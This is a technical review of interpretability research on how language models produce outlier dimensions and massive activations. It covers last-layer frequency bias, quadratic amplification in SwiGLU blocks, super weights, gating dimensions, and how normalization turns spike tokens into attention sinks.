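Macocco and colleagues also plotted how often each model predicts a token against how often the token occurs in WikiText, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 means that predictions rise in proportion to frequency. Pythia-12B's slope was 1.35 intact and 0.74 without its outliers, so the intact model predicts common tokens too often and the ablated one too rarely. The intact slope may not mean that the model overestimates the probability of common words, because the researchers counted only its top prediction. If a model correctly gives "the" a 30 per cent chance and a hundred rarer words less than 1 per cent each, its top prediction will be "the" every time.

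### From a large value to a preference for "the"

Let $c_i$ be the value of dimension $i$ in the last layer, and $u_{t,i}$ the entry for token $t$ and dimension $i$ in the unembedding matrix. If $O$ is the set of outlier dimensions, the logit of token $t$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{logit}_t = \sum_{i \in O} c_i\,u_{t,i} + \sum_{i \notin O} c_i\,u_{t,i} .$$

If $c_i$ is large and positive on nearly every input, it raises the logit of every token with a large positive $u_{t,i}$, almost regardless of the text. In the unembedding matrices of these models, the entries at many outlier dimensions correlate with token frequency, while those at most other dimensions hardly do. Some of the correlations are negative, but a negative entry also raises the logit when $c_i$ is negative.

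In Pythia-12B, the 36 outlier dimensions together add about 5 to the logit of a favoured token such as "the" when the model predicts it. The other 5,084 dimensions together add a similar amount.

The outliers can keep raising the logit for "the" even when the model predicts another word. Macocco and colleagues looked at passages where Pythia-12B predicts "States". The outliers still added about 5 logits to "the" and only a little to "States". The model predicted "States" because the other 5,084 dimensions together gave it an advantage larger than the one the outliers gave "the".

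Here is the same competition with partly invented numbers. The outliers add 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", and the other dimensions add 6 to "the" and 14 to "States". The totals are 11 and 15, so the model predicts "States". Zeroing the outliers changes the totals to 6 and 14, and the prediction stays the same. In a closer case, the other dimensions add 6 to "the" and only 8 to "States". With the outliers, "the" wins by 11 to 9, and without them "States" wins by 8 to 6. Zeroing the outliers therefore shifts close decisions toward rarer words. This would explain both the greater variety of predictions and the lower accuracy, because the common word is more often correct in a close decision.

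The researchers found the same pattern for up to ten tokens in each of the first five models in the table, including "times" and "command" in Pythia-12B. They chose tokens that the model predicts equally often with and without its outliers. The preference for common words probably seldom determines whether the model predicts such tokens, so the sample may contain few cases where the top candidates score nearly the same.

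In OLMo-2-13B, the outliers lower the logits of both kinds of token, but they lower those of the favoured tokens less. The effect is the same, because only differences between logits affect the probabilities.

If the outlier values never changed at all, the first sum in the equation would be a fixed number for each token. It would then be a bias in the ordinary mathematical sense, a constant that the model adds regardless of the input. There is a good reason for a language model to have one. By Bayes' rule,

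$$\log P(t \mid \text{context}) = \log P(t) + \log \frac{P(\text{context} \mid t)}{P(\text{context})} .$$

The first term depends only on how common the token is, and the second on how well the token fits the context. A model with a built-in constant for the first term can use its other dimensions for the second. A difference of 5 logits between "the" and a word about 150 times rarer is also plausible, because it multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

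The real outliers are not perfectly constant. The criterion only requires an extreme value on half of the inputs, and some outliers' values rise or fall with the frequency of the token the model predicts, so those outliers must respond to the context at least a little. Mean ablation, which fixes each outlier at its average value, would show how much this variation matters. If the outliers work purely as a bias, accuracy should stay almost unchanged. Macocco and colleagues only set them to zero, which removes both the constant and the variation.

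The paper also notes that many ordinary dimensions correlate with token frequency, but it does not test the effect of ablating them. The outliers may be the most visible part of a larger mechanism.

### The weights that produce the outliers

Since most of these dimensions are not outliers in earlier layers, Macocco and colleagues looked for the cause in the model's last steps. One candidate is the output matrix of the final feed-forward block. They used singular value decomposition to find this matrix's output directions and rank them by how strongly the matrix writes along them. They called a coordinate a "spike" if it was more than 3 standard deviations from its direction's mean.

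In Pythia-12B, 4 of the 7 spikes in the strongest direction and 25 of the 43 in the second strongest are at outlier dimensions. Only 36 of the model's 5,120 dimensions are outliers, so chance would put about 0.3 of the 43 spikes there. In the final LayerNorm, 16 of the 52 spikes in the weights and 20 of the 39 in the biases are also at outlier dimensions.

The source of the outliers differs between models. In Llama-3-8B and OPT-13B, only the feed-forward matrix seems to contribute, while in StableLM-12B the normalization weights matter most. The evidence is that the large weights and the outliers occur in the same dimensions. Nobody edited these weights to see whether the outliers would vanish. Still, we would expect values that stay large on most inputs to come from large fixed weights. The LayerNorm bias is an especially clear case, since it is the same for every token.

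### Outliers during training

EleutherAI published copies of Pythia-12B from throughout its training, so Macocco and colleagues could repeat the ablation at different stages.

| Training step | Outliers | Of these, still outliers at the end | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2,000 | 7 | 3 | 26.4 | 26.5 |
| 3,000 | 22 | 7 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
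| 4,000 | 38 | 11 | 31.1 | 30.7 |
| 5,000 | 42 | 12 | 32.4 | 30.7 |
| 16,000 | 22 | 9 | 37.6 | 34.3 |
| 64,000 | 21 | 18 | 41.1 | 35.7 |
| 143,000 (end) | 36 | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 |

Most of the early growth in outliers happens between steps 2,000 and 4,000, and zeroing them begins to reduce accuracy at about the same time. The reduction keeps growing, as it did in BERT-base. Between step 64,000 and the end of training, the intact model gains 1.9 points while the model without its outliers loses 1.4.

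The model develops its preference for common words before most of its outlier dimensions. At training step 500, it has only one outlier dimension, yet it predicts just 667 different tokens and greatly overuses "the", "that" and "and". Other language models start the same way. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) analysed more than 1,400 model checkpoints, including some from the Pythia family and from two architectures that are not transformers. In every model, the predictions first came to follow the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. Even late in training, the models gave common words more probability than the frequencies of five-word sequences would justify.

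A model can favour common words without outlier dimensions, as Pythia-12B did early in training. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers later took over this function, which left the other dimensions free to process context. Which dimensions are outliers seems to matter little, since only 11 of the 38 outliers at step 4,000 were still outliers at the end of training.

### Frequency bias elsewhere in the model

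Researchers had already found that smaller models have a constant preference for common words. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) studied the bias vector $\beta$ of the last LayerNorm in BERT and GPT-2. Adding $\beta$ to every final hidden state adds a fixed amount, $\beta \cdot u_t$, to the logit of each token $t$. In the smallest GPT-2, these amounts had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency.

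Kobayashi and colleagues then removed the bias and averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 texts. They compared this average with the word frequencies in the training data using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Removing the bias raised the divergence from 0.14 to 0.83 in the smallest GPT-2, but only from 0.14 to 0.17 in the largest, GPT-2 XL. Perplexity also rose much more in the smallest model, from 19.4 to 65.9, than in the largest, from 11.4 to 12.1.

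The results from Pythia-12B and the other four models make it more likely that larger models keep much of their frequency bias outside this one vector than that they need the bias less. The two findings also partly overlap, since many of the largest values in Pythia-12B's LayerNorm bias are at the outlier dimensions.

The Llama, Mistral, OLMo-2 and Qwen models have no bias in their final normalization, so perhaps they develop outliers to make up for the missing bias. But models don't always use a bias when they have one. BERT has a separate output bias with one number for every token in its vocabulary, which is the most obvious place to store word frequencies. Removing it from BERT-base raised the divergence only from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.39 when the LayerNorm bias was removed.

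Wang (2026), in *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling*, found a similar preference for frequent tokens in small recurrent models, which update a single vector as they read each token. The average of this vector, passed through the output matrix, gives the most common tokens, such as the comma, "and" and "the". When Wang added an explicit output bias to one model, the average vector shrank by only 6 per cent. Wang suggests that the average may also serve another purpose, such as keeping the vector at a steady size for normalization, but did not test this by removing it.

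Single neurons can help correct the constant preference for frequent words when it doesn't fit the context. A neuron here is one of the intermediate numbers in a feed-forward block. It adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, scaled by its activation on the current token. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found "token frequency neurons" in the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency.

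To identify them, Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at its average activity and measured how much the model's loss changed. They then undid only the part of the change that lay along the frequency direction. If $l$ is the vector of all the original logits, $l'$ the vector after the ablation, and $v$ the vector of log frequencies with its mean subtracted, the corrected logits are

$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v .$$

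If this correction removes much of the ablation's effect, the neuron must work largely by shifting predictions towards or away from common tokens. (The same block contains "entropy neurons", which work differently. They write in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores, which makes the hidden state larger, so the final normalization shrinks everything else. The model becomes less confident but usually keeps the same top guess.)

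When neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M is more active, the model's predictions move closer to the overall token frequencies, but common tokens become less likely and rare ones more likely. Stolfo and colleagues infer that the model on average predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants. This would make sense if a constant in the last layer sometimes favoured common tokens too strongly and neurons like this one reduced the excess. Macocco and colleagues raise the possibility of a link between outlier dimensions and such neurons but leave it to future work, and nobody appears to have tested both in the same model.

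Follow-up work has concentrated on rare words. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) used the same kind of ablation on Pythia and GPT-2 models and found that about 1 per cent of the neurons in the last feed-forward block have an unusually strong influence on predictions of rare tokens. No such group stood out for common tokens. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, reports that the rare-token group forms gradually during training. Common words may not need special neurons if a constant already favours them, though neither paper examines outlier dimensions.

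*Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) shows that a built-in preference of this kind can cause errors. Small digits are more common than large ones in training text, and six models produced too many of them even on arithmetic problems whose answers contained every digit equally often. In Mistral-7B, the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small. The paper traces the preference mainly to neurons in late feed-forward blocks, and switching off a few of these neurons corrected some wrong answers.

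Common words also dominate predictions much earlier in the network. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a linear map for each layer to translate its hidden states into predictions. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top guess was one of the ten most frequent tokens more than 75 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent after the last layer. They explain this as the best available guess before the model has gathered any context. However, the maps have their own bias terms and were trained to imitate the model's final predictions, so some of the early preference for common words could come from the maps, although the researchers also ran checks on them.

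### Three models that do not fit

OPT-13B and Gemma-9B have outlier dimensions but barely use them for prediction. Zeroing them lowers accuracy by less than half a point, and their contributions to the logits of the favoured tokens sum to nearly zero. Individual outliers can still have large effects that cancel out. When only its four outliers are kept, OPT-13B predicts "I" for 46,181 of the 50,000 passages, which looks more like a default output than a useful prediction. These are also the only two models whose last layer does not have many more outliers than the layers before it. Macocco and colleagues suspect that the outliers in both models do something else, perhaps related to attention.

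A possible clue is that OPT-13B and Gemma-9B are the only two of the eight models that use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute logits. In such a model, any column of the matrix that favours common tokens at the output is also part of every input token's embedding, which could make it a poor place to store frequency. Sharing the matrix doesn't always prevent a frequency bias, because GPT-2 also shares it and has such a bias in its LayerNorm. This is only a guess, since the eight models differ in many other ways and are too few to separate the causes.

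StableLM-12B depends on its outliers more than any other model in the group, but zeroing them shifts its predictions in the opposite direction, towards common words. Accuracy falls from 49.4 to 30.2 per cent, and the number of different predicted tokens falls from 8,029 to 1,821. The slope between token frequency and predictions rises from 1.27 to 1.72, a shift towards common words that BERT also shows in Puccetti and colleagues' experiments. With only its outliers left, StableLM-12B has no strongly favoured token, and it gives the correct token a far lower probability than random guessing would. A standing preference for frequent words therefore cannot explain why the model depends on its outliers.

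## The machinery view: how massive activations arise on first and delimiter tokens

The last-layer outliers are large on most inputs. Massive activations are much larger, but they occur in the middle layers and on only a few tokens. Researchers have traced how trained models produce them, in some cases down to a single weight.

### Which tokens spike, and how little the values vary

Sun, Chen and colleagues sorted decoders into three groups by which tokens have massive activations. In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the first token does. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop or line break does too. In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, so do other delimiters and some words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of". The activations can exceed 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. In each model they occur in a few fixed dimensions, such as 2100 and 4743 in LLaMA2-13B.

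The values depend very little on the text. Over 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the larger spike in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. The variation is about 5.5 per cent of the average in both cases, and only about 1 per cent in LLaMA2-13B. For comparison, a value in the top 1 per cent of the same LLaMA2-7B hidden states averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so even its sign changed from text to text. A spike can therefore tell later layers that a token is first or a delimiter, but hardly anything else about the text. (Fixing the spikes at their averages leaves the model's performance almost unchanged, a result that matters for interpreting ablations.)

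The activations in the two dimensions also keep a nearly constant ratio. In one LLaMA2-7B hidden state, the four massive activations measured 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. Presumably the first two belong to one token and the last two to another. The ratio is then 1.69 for the first token and 1.68 for the second, although the second token's activations are less than a third as large.

Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training might favour these tokens because the first token is the only one that all the others can attend to, and overwriting a full stop loses little meaning. Both would therefore be convenient places to store a constant. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain how the network singles these tokens out.

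### From injection to cancellation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues followed the three largest values through the network and found that they rise abruptly, stay level and then fall abruptly. The table lists the blocks that cause the rise and fall. It counts attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the even-numbered blocks are feed-forward.

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks that inject the spike | Blocks that cancel it |
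|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In LLaMA2-7B, the tokens that will spike have values of ordinary size until block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2. Block 4 adds extreme values to the residual stream, which carries them through the middle layers. Block 62, in layer 31, then cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Every block in the table that adds the extreme values is a feed-forward block, but attention blocks sometimes help cancel them.

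Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, had already identified the same two layers of LLaMA2-7B with a different method. They collected hidden states with a norm above 500 from Wikipedia text and found that pairs of them differed in direction by only 3.1 degrees on average, regardless of token, text or layer. They approximated each layer by a single matrix and computed the direction in which that matrix produces its largest output. This direction was within 6.05 degrees of the direction of the large hidden states in layer 2 and within 2.93 degrees in layer 31. The angles were large in the layers between, which barely change the spike.

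They explain the cancelling by approximating a layer as a linear map from $x$ to $x + Rx$. If the result is close to zero, then $Rx \approx -x$, so the spike must lie along an eigenvector of $R$ with a negative eigenvalue. Layer 31 has such an eigenvector. The approximation leaves out the division by the root mean square, so it should be more reliable for the direction of the cancelling vector than for its size.

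### The quadratic amplifier

How can one block turn an ordinary vector into one with values in the thousands? Llama and Qwen models use a feed-forward design called SwiGLU. From the normalized input $h$, the block computes two sets of several thousand intermediate numbers. It passes the first set through a smooth gate, multiplies the two sets together number by number, and writes a weighted sum of the products into each dimension of the stream. For output dimension $k$,

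$$y_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\text{SiLU}(g_i\cdot h)\,(u_i\cdot h), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the weight vectors that produce the two versions of intermediate number $i$, and $D_{ki}$ is the weight on the product of those versions in dimension $k$. The gate returns almost exactly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and almost 0 when $z$ is large and negative.

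Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and found that for spike tokens the gate's output was close to its input, in both direction and length. If we replace $\text{SiLU}(z)$ by $z$, the output becomes

$$y_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i\cdot h)(u_i\cdot h) = h^\top U_k\,h, \qquad U_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,g_i u_i^\top .$$

This is a quadratic form, so every term contains a product of two entries of $h$. Its value stays the same if we replace $U_k$ by the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac12(U_k + U_k^\top)$, which has perpendicular unit eigenvectors $s_{k,r}$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_{k,r}$. In terms of these,

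$$y_k \approx \sum_r \lambda_{k,r}\,(s_{k,r}\cdot h)^2 .$$

For an ordinary dimension, no eigenvalue stands out. For the spike dimensions, one eigenvalue is orders of magnitude larger than the others, and its eigenvector is nearly the same in all of them. Call this shared trigger direction $s$ and the large eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. Since RMSNorm gives $h$ the length $\sqrt d$ (its learned weights can be folded into the matrices that follow), the projection $s\cdot h$ equals $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $s$. Hence

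$$y_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\,d\cos^2\theta .$$

The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, which drops the square and does not follow from the line before it. This error understates the size of the effect. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $\cos\theta = 0.5$, the printed expression gives a factor of 32 instead of 1,024.

Under the correct formula, alignment alone can make the output about a thousand times larger. For a vector in a random direction, $\cos^2\theta$ averages $1/d$, so the output is about $\lambda_k$. If $\lambda_k = 2.5$ (an invented eigenvalue), a token in a random direction receives about 2.5 in dimension $k$, while a token with $\cos\theta = 0.5$ receives 2,560, roughly the size of the real spike in LLaMA2-7B.

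The formula also accounts for the constant ratio. For two spike dimensions $k$ and $l$, the ratio $y_k/y_l$ is $\lambda_k/\lambda_l$ whatever the angle, so a less well aligned token has spikes that are smaller by the same factor in both dimensions. This fits the ratios of 1.69 and 1.68 and the matching 5.5 per cent variation in the two dimensions.

The weights themselves suggest why the spike dimensions share an eigenvector. For certain intermediate numbers $i$, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large entries $D_{ki}$ in the spike dimensions, along with vectors $g_i$ and $u_i$ that were almost parallel. Take the simplest case, in which only one $i$ matters and both vectors point along $s$. Then

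$$U_k \approx D_{ki}\,\|g_i\|\,\|u_i\|\;s\,s^\top ,$$

so $s$ is the eigenvector for every $k$, and each eigenvalue is proportional to $D_{ki}$. The ratio between two spikes is then the ratio between two weights in the same column of the output matrix.

As a broader check, they computed the overall size of $U_k$ for every dimension in every feed-forward block of LLaMA2-7B. It was exceptionally large only for the spike dimensions in the blocks that inject or cancel spikes.

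The learned weights of the RMSNorm just before the block can strengthen the effect. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B, where the spike appears in layer 7, about the same depth as in the two larger Qwen3 models. In earlier layers, the first token's vector was about as long as the other tokens' vectors after RMSNorm. At layer 7 it was much longer, with more of its length in the dimensions with the largest learned weights. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main source of the spike and that the RMSNorm weights regulate its scale. This is compatible with the amplifier, since folding those weights into $g_i$ and $u_i$ makes them part of $S_k$.

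SwiGLU can't be the only route to massive activations, because GPT-2 has them and uses a simpler feed-forward block without the multiplication.

### Why almost any first token spikes

The amplifier needs a token whose vector lies close to $s$. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at the start of an input and counted how many spiked. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 did, and across seven Llama and Qwen models the share ranged from 98.40 to 99.93 per cent. Most of the tokens that didn't spike were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly moved from their random starting values, probably because training seldom updated them. In later positions, the tokens that had spiked at the start rarely did so.

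Ning and colleagues ran a similar test on LLaMA-7B and found that tokens spiked even without the special marker that opened all of the model's training texts, so the trigger is the token's position rather than the marker.

A rotary model can still tell that a token comes first, because attention treats that token differently. The first token of a decoder can see only itself, so every head gives it a weight of exactly 1, whatever the queries and keys. If $V_a$ is the matrix with which head $a$ reads a token and $O_a$ the matrix with which it writes the result, then the attention output for the first token is

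$$\text{Attn}(h_1) = \sum_a O_a V_a\,h_1 = M h_1 .$$

The matrix $M$ is the same for every text. Later tokens receive a mixture of their own and earlier tokens' content, in proportions that depend on the text. Training can therefore adjust $M$ to move first tokens towards $s$ without doing the same to later tokens.

Wang and colleagues' measurements support this. They used a linear approximation of the feed-forward block in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B to find the direction that the block amplifies most, then projected each token's vector onto that direction just before the block. The projection was around 1.5 when a token came first and much smaller when the same token came second. The block then increased the average vector length of first tokens about 270-fold. When they removed the attention blocks and fed in each vocabulary token separately, most tokens no longer spiked. So most tokens need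 attention to spike in first position, even though a first token can attend only to itself.

This account does not yet explain why a fixed matrix, which normally sends different vectors to different places, sends nearly 32,000 of them towards one direction. The token embeddings might share a component that $M$ maps onto $s$. That would fit the exceptions, since embeddings near their random starting values would lack this component. The feed-forward block in layer 1 might also contribute. Wang and colleagues tried random vectors in first position and found that these also ended up longer than ordinary later tokens, though sometimes shorter than real first tokens. A shared component in the learned embeddings can therefore be only part of the explanation.

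### Why delimiters spike too

Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that full stops and line breaks come close to the situation of the first token, which can attend only to itself. The embeddings of these delimiters are nearly parallel to the learned weights of the early RMSNorms, so they come out of normalization with unusually large values. These values lead many attention heads to put most of a delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself, whatever came before it. If a full stop attends almost only to itself, its attention output is close to $M h$, as it would be in first position, and the same matrix moves it towards $s$.

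The experiment without attention creates a problem for this account. Of the five LLaMA2-7B tokens with the longest vectors after layer 2, four also spike later in a text: the full stop, the Chinese full stop, the line break and the special marker that opens a text. All of them spiked without any attention blocks. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention plays an insignificant role in delimiter spikes.

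That conclusion is too strong for LLaMA2-7B, where only the first full stop or line break in a text has massive activations. Without attention, every full stop would have the same hidden state, so all of them would have massive activations. Attention must therefore prevent massive activations on the later ones.

The two accounts can be partly reconciled. The embedding of a full stop may already point towards the trigger direction, even without $M$. If the full stop then attends to itself, it would preserve this alignment by keeping out the content of other tokens. This still doesn't explain why the first full stop develops a massive activation and the second doesn't.

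### One weight that cripples a model

If spikes depend on a few large entries in one matrix, removing a single entry should have a visible effect. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one such entry, which they call a super weight, can ruin a model. To find a super weight, they run a single prompt and look for a feed-forward block with an extreme intermediate value and an extreme output value. The positions of those two values give the weight's column and row, respectively.

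The first Llama-7B has one super weight. Yu and colleagues compared removing it with removing the 7,000 largest other weights.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1 | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2 | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1 | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, spike restored | 50.1 | 721 |

The super weight is smaller than some of the 7,000, so size alone doesn't make a weight important. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training (2026)* reports that zeroing the published super weights severely damaged all five models tested, while zeroing the largest-magnitude weights in two other models had no effect. The amplifier explains this, because a weight $D_{ki}$ can produce a spike only if intermediate number $i$ is very large on some token.

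Removing the super weight from Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75 per cent, which is direct evidence that the weight causes most of it. Yu and colleagues then restored the massive activation by hand (last row of the table), and they calculate that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. But two of the seven restored scores, 56.93 and 70.01, are identical to the intact model's scores, which could be a copying error. On the other five tasks, the restoration recovered only about 31 per cent of the loss. By either figure, the super weight must do more than create the massive activation. It writes to the same dimension for every token, and the restoration does not replace its smaller effects on ordinary tokens.

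After the removal, Llama-7B gave "the" about twice its normal probability, the full stop about five times and the comma about ten times. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4 per cent probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0 per cent. Macocco and colleagues saw the opposite effect in Pythia-12B, where zeroing the last-layer outliers made rare words more frequent. Massive activations therefore do not supply the model's standing preference for common words. The damaged model has probably lost most of the context and falls back on that preference.

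Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights. Phi-3-mini has six, in rows 525, 1113 and 1693 of column 808 in one layer and the same three rows of column 2723 in a later one. In the simplest version of the amplifier, one intermediate number feeds all the spike dimensions at once, which would produce a column of large weights like either of these.

### One input dimension that gates the spike

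In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the spike appears in layer 2. Mao and colleagues fed the model sequences of five random tokens and compared the inputs to that layer's feed-forward block. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.807 in dimension 894 and absolute values below 2 in every other dimension. The other four tokens had values between −0.763 and 1.029 in dimension 894. Mao and colleagues call dimension 894 the massive activation gating channel.

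To test its effect, they gave the block artificial random inputs and moved the largest value into dimension 894. The output spiked, and larger values gave larger spikes. Moving the largest value into dimension 0 or 1742 instead produced no spike. They tested only these two other dimensions, but a calculation from the weights covers all 2,048.

For this calculation, let dimension $m$ of the input take the value $x$ and let $x$ grow. The gate for intermediate number $i$ lets $x$ through if its weight $g_{i,m}$ is positive and shuts if the weight is negative. The output therefore approaches

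$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{i:\,g_{i,m}>0} g_{i,m}\,u_{i,m}\,D_i ,$$

where $D_i$ is column $i$ of the output matrix. For dimension 894, a single column, number 1417, accounts for 99.98 per cent of the squared coefficients (with each column scaled to length 1). That column has the shape of a massive activation, with nearly all its size in a few entries. No other input dimension concentrates the output so strongly on one column.

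Mao and colleagues found a gating dimension in all six models they examined. They also repeated the test of whether the gate is nearly linear. The figures in the last two columns below would both be 1 if the gate passed its input unchanged.

| Model | Layer of the spike | Gating dimension | Sign that triggers it | Similarity of gate input and output (cosine) | Output length as a share of input length |
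|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | positive | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the near-linear assumption holds approximately only in LLaMA2-7B, which is evidence against the derivation by Sun, Canziani and colleagues as a general account. It is weaker evidence against the amplifier itself, because the two figures cover all of a block's intermediate numbers and only a few of those produce the spike. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gate can shut off most of the numbers and still pass the important ones almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues' own formula is also quadratic. The sum in $U_k$ then has to run only over the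 numbers whose gates are open.

A further experiment casts doubt on the claim that one dimension controls the spike. Mao and colleagues changed only dimension 894 of the first token and measured the average share of attention that the token received in the next layer, which is normally high when the token spikes. The share was 0.89 at the dimension's natural value of 8.81, and still about 0.89 when they set the dimension to 0 or −2.5. It fell to about 0.46 only at −7.5 and below, and the massive activations were gone when they checked at −25.

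If dimension 894 alone produced the spike, setting it to 0 should have been enough to remove it. A trigger direction spread over many dimensions explains the result better. Dimension 894 is its largest component, but the others together still push the gate open, and it takes a clearly negative value to outweigh them. If a single gate is responsible, the other dimensions contribute as much as a value somewhere between 2.5 and 7.5 in dimension 894 would. (The experiment measured attention, so the spike may have shrunk at 0 without the share of attention changing.)

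The choice of dimension was also less straightforward in QwQ-32B, because several of the dimensions in which the first token differed most from the second already carried massive activations. Mao and colleagues chose the dimension with the largest difference among those that did not.

### The same circuit in LLaMA2-7B

All five accounts cover LLaMA2-7B, so we can compare them on that model. The table numbers layers from one and uses the published indices for dimensions, rows and columns.

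| Source | What it identifies | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Sun, Chen and colleagues | massive activations | dimensions 1415 and 2533, from layer 2 to layer 30 |
| Wang and colleagues | a trigger direction and a cancelling layer | feed-forward block of layer 2; layer 31 |
| Sun, Canziani and colleagues | a quadratic amplifier and its cancellation | feed-forward blocks of layers 2 and 31 |
| Yu and colleagues | one critical output weight | layer 2, row 2533, column 7890 |
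| Mao and colleagues | a gating dimension and two dominant columns | layer 2, dimension 310, columns 7890 and 10411 |

The super weight's row is one of the two spike dimensions, and its column is one of the two that the gating dimension selects. This match is too close to be coincidence, so the accounts describe the same circuit at different points. A first token has a large value in dimension 310, which is probably the largest component of the trigger direction. This makes intermediate number 7890 very large, and the super weight passes it on to dimension 2533. Column 10411 has a similar effect in parallel, which may be why part of a spike can remain after one weight is removed. Nobody has yet published the direct check, which is to compute $s$ for this block and measure how much of it lies in dimension 310.

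LLaMA2-13B also fits this pattern, as far as the sources cover it. The spike appears in layer 4, and the super weight is in row 4743 of that layer's output matrix. That row again corresponds to a spike dimension.

Other models have super weights in more layers. Yu and colleagues list four for OLMo-7B, in layers 2, 3, 8 and 25, although they write that super weights always occur in an early layer. All four are in row 269, so blocks far apart in the network still write to the same dimension.

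## The machinery view: what normalization and attention do with massive activations

Each block of a pre-norm decoder normalizes its input, which scales down massive activations. After normalization, tokens with massive activations have almost identical vectors, which gives attention heads a target that is nearly the same in every text.

### How RMSNorm makes spike tokens alike

For the two spike tokens in the LLaMA2-7B example from Sun, Chen and colleagues, the root mean square depends almost entirely on the spikes. Ignoring signs and learned weights, and pairing up the four massive activations as before, RMSNorm has this effect:

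| | Larger spike | Smaller spike | Typical value |
|---|---|---|---|
| First spike token, in the stream | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| First spike token, after RMSNorm | 55.1 | 32.5 | 0.004 |
| Second spike token, in the stream | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Second spike token, after RMSNorm | 55.0 | 32.7 | 0.014 |

The spikes are now below 64, the maximum for this model, and the vectors are sparse because the other 4,094 coordinates are close to zero. The two tokens' vectors are also almost identical, because the division cancels the size of the spikes and leaves only their nearly fixed ratio.

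Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, the vectors of different spike tokens point in different directions before the block that injects the spikes. After that block, they point in almost the same direction, with cosine similarity approaching 1.

The next block therefore receives almost no information about the token's identity. The residual stream still holds that information in its ordinary coordinates, but normalization makes them so small in the block's input that they have little effect. Once a late block cancels the spikes, the ordinary coordinates are their usual size after normalization again.

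### From a fixed vector to an attention sink

Besides a query and a key, an attention head computes a value for each token, which is what other tokens receive when they attend to it. All three are products of the normalized hidden state and a weight matrix. For a spike token $s$, only the spike dimensions contribute much, so its key is approximately

$$k_s \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde h_i\, w_i ,$$

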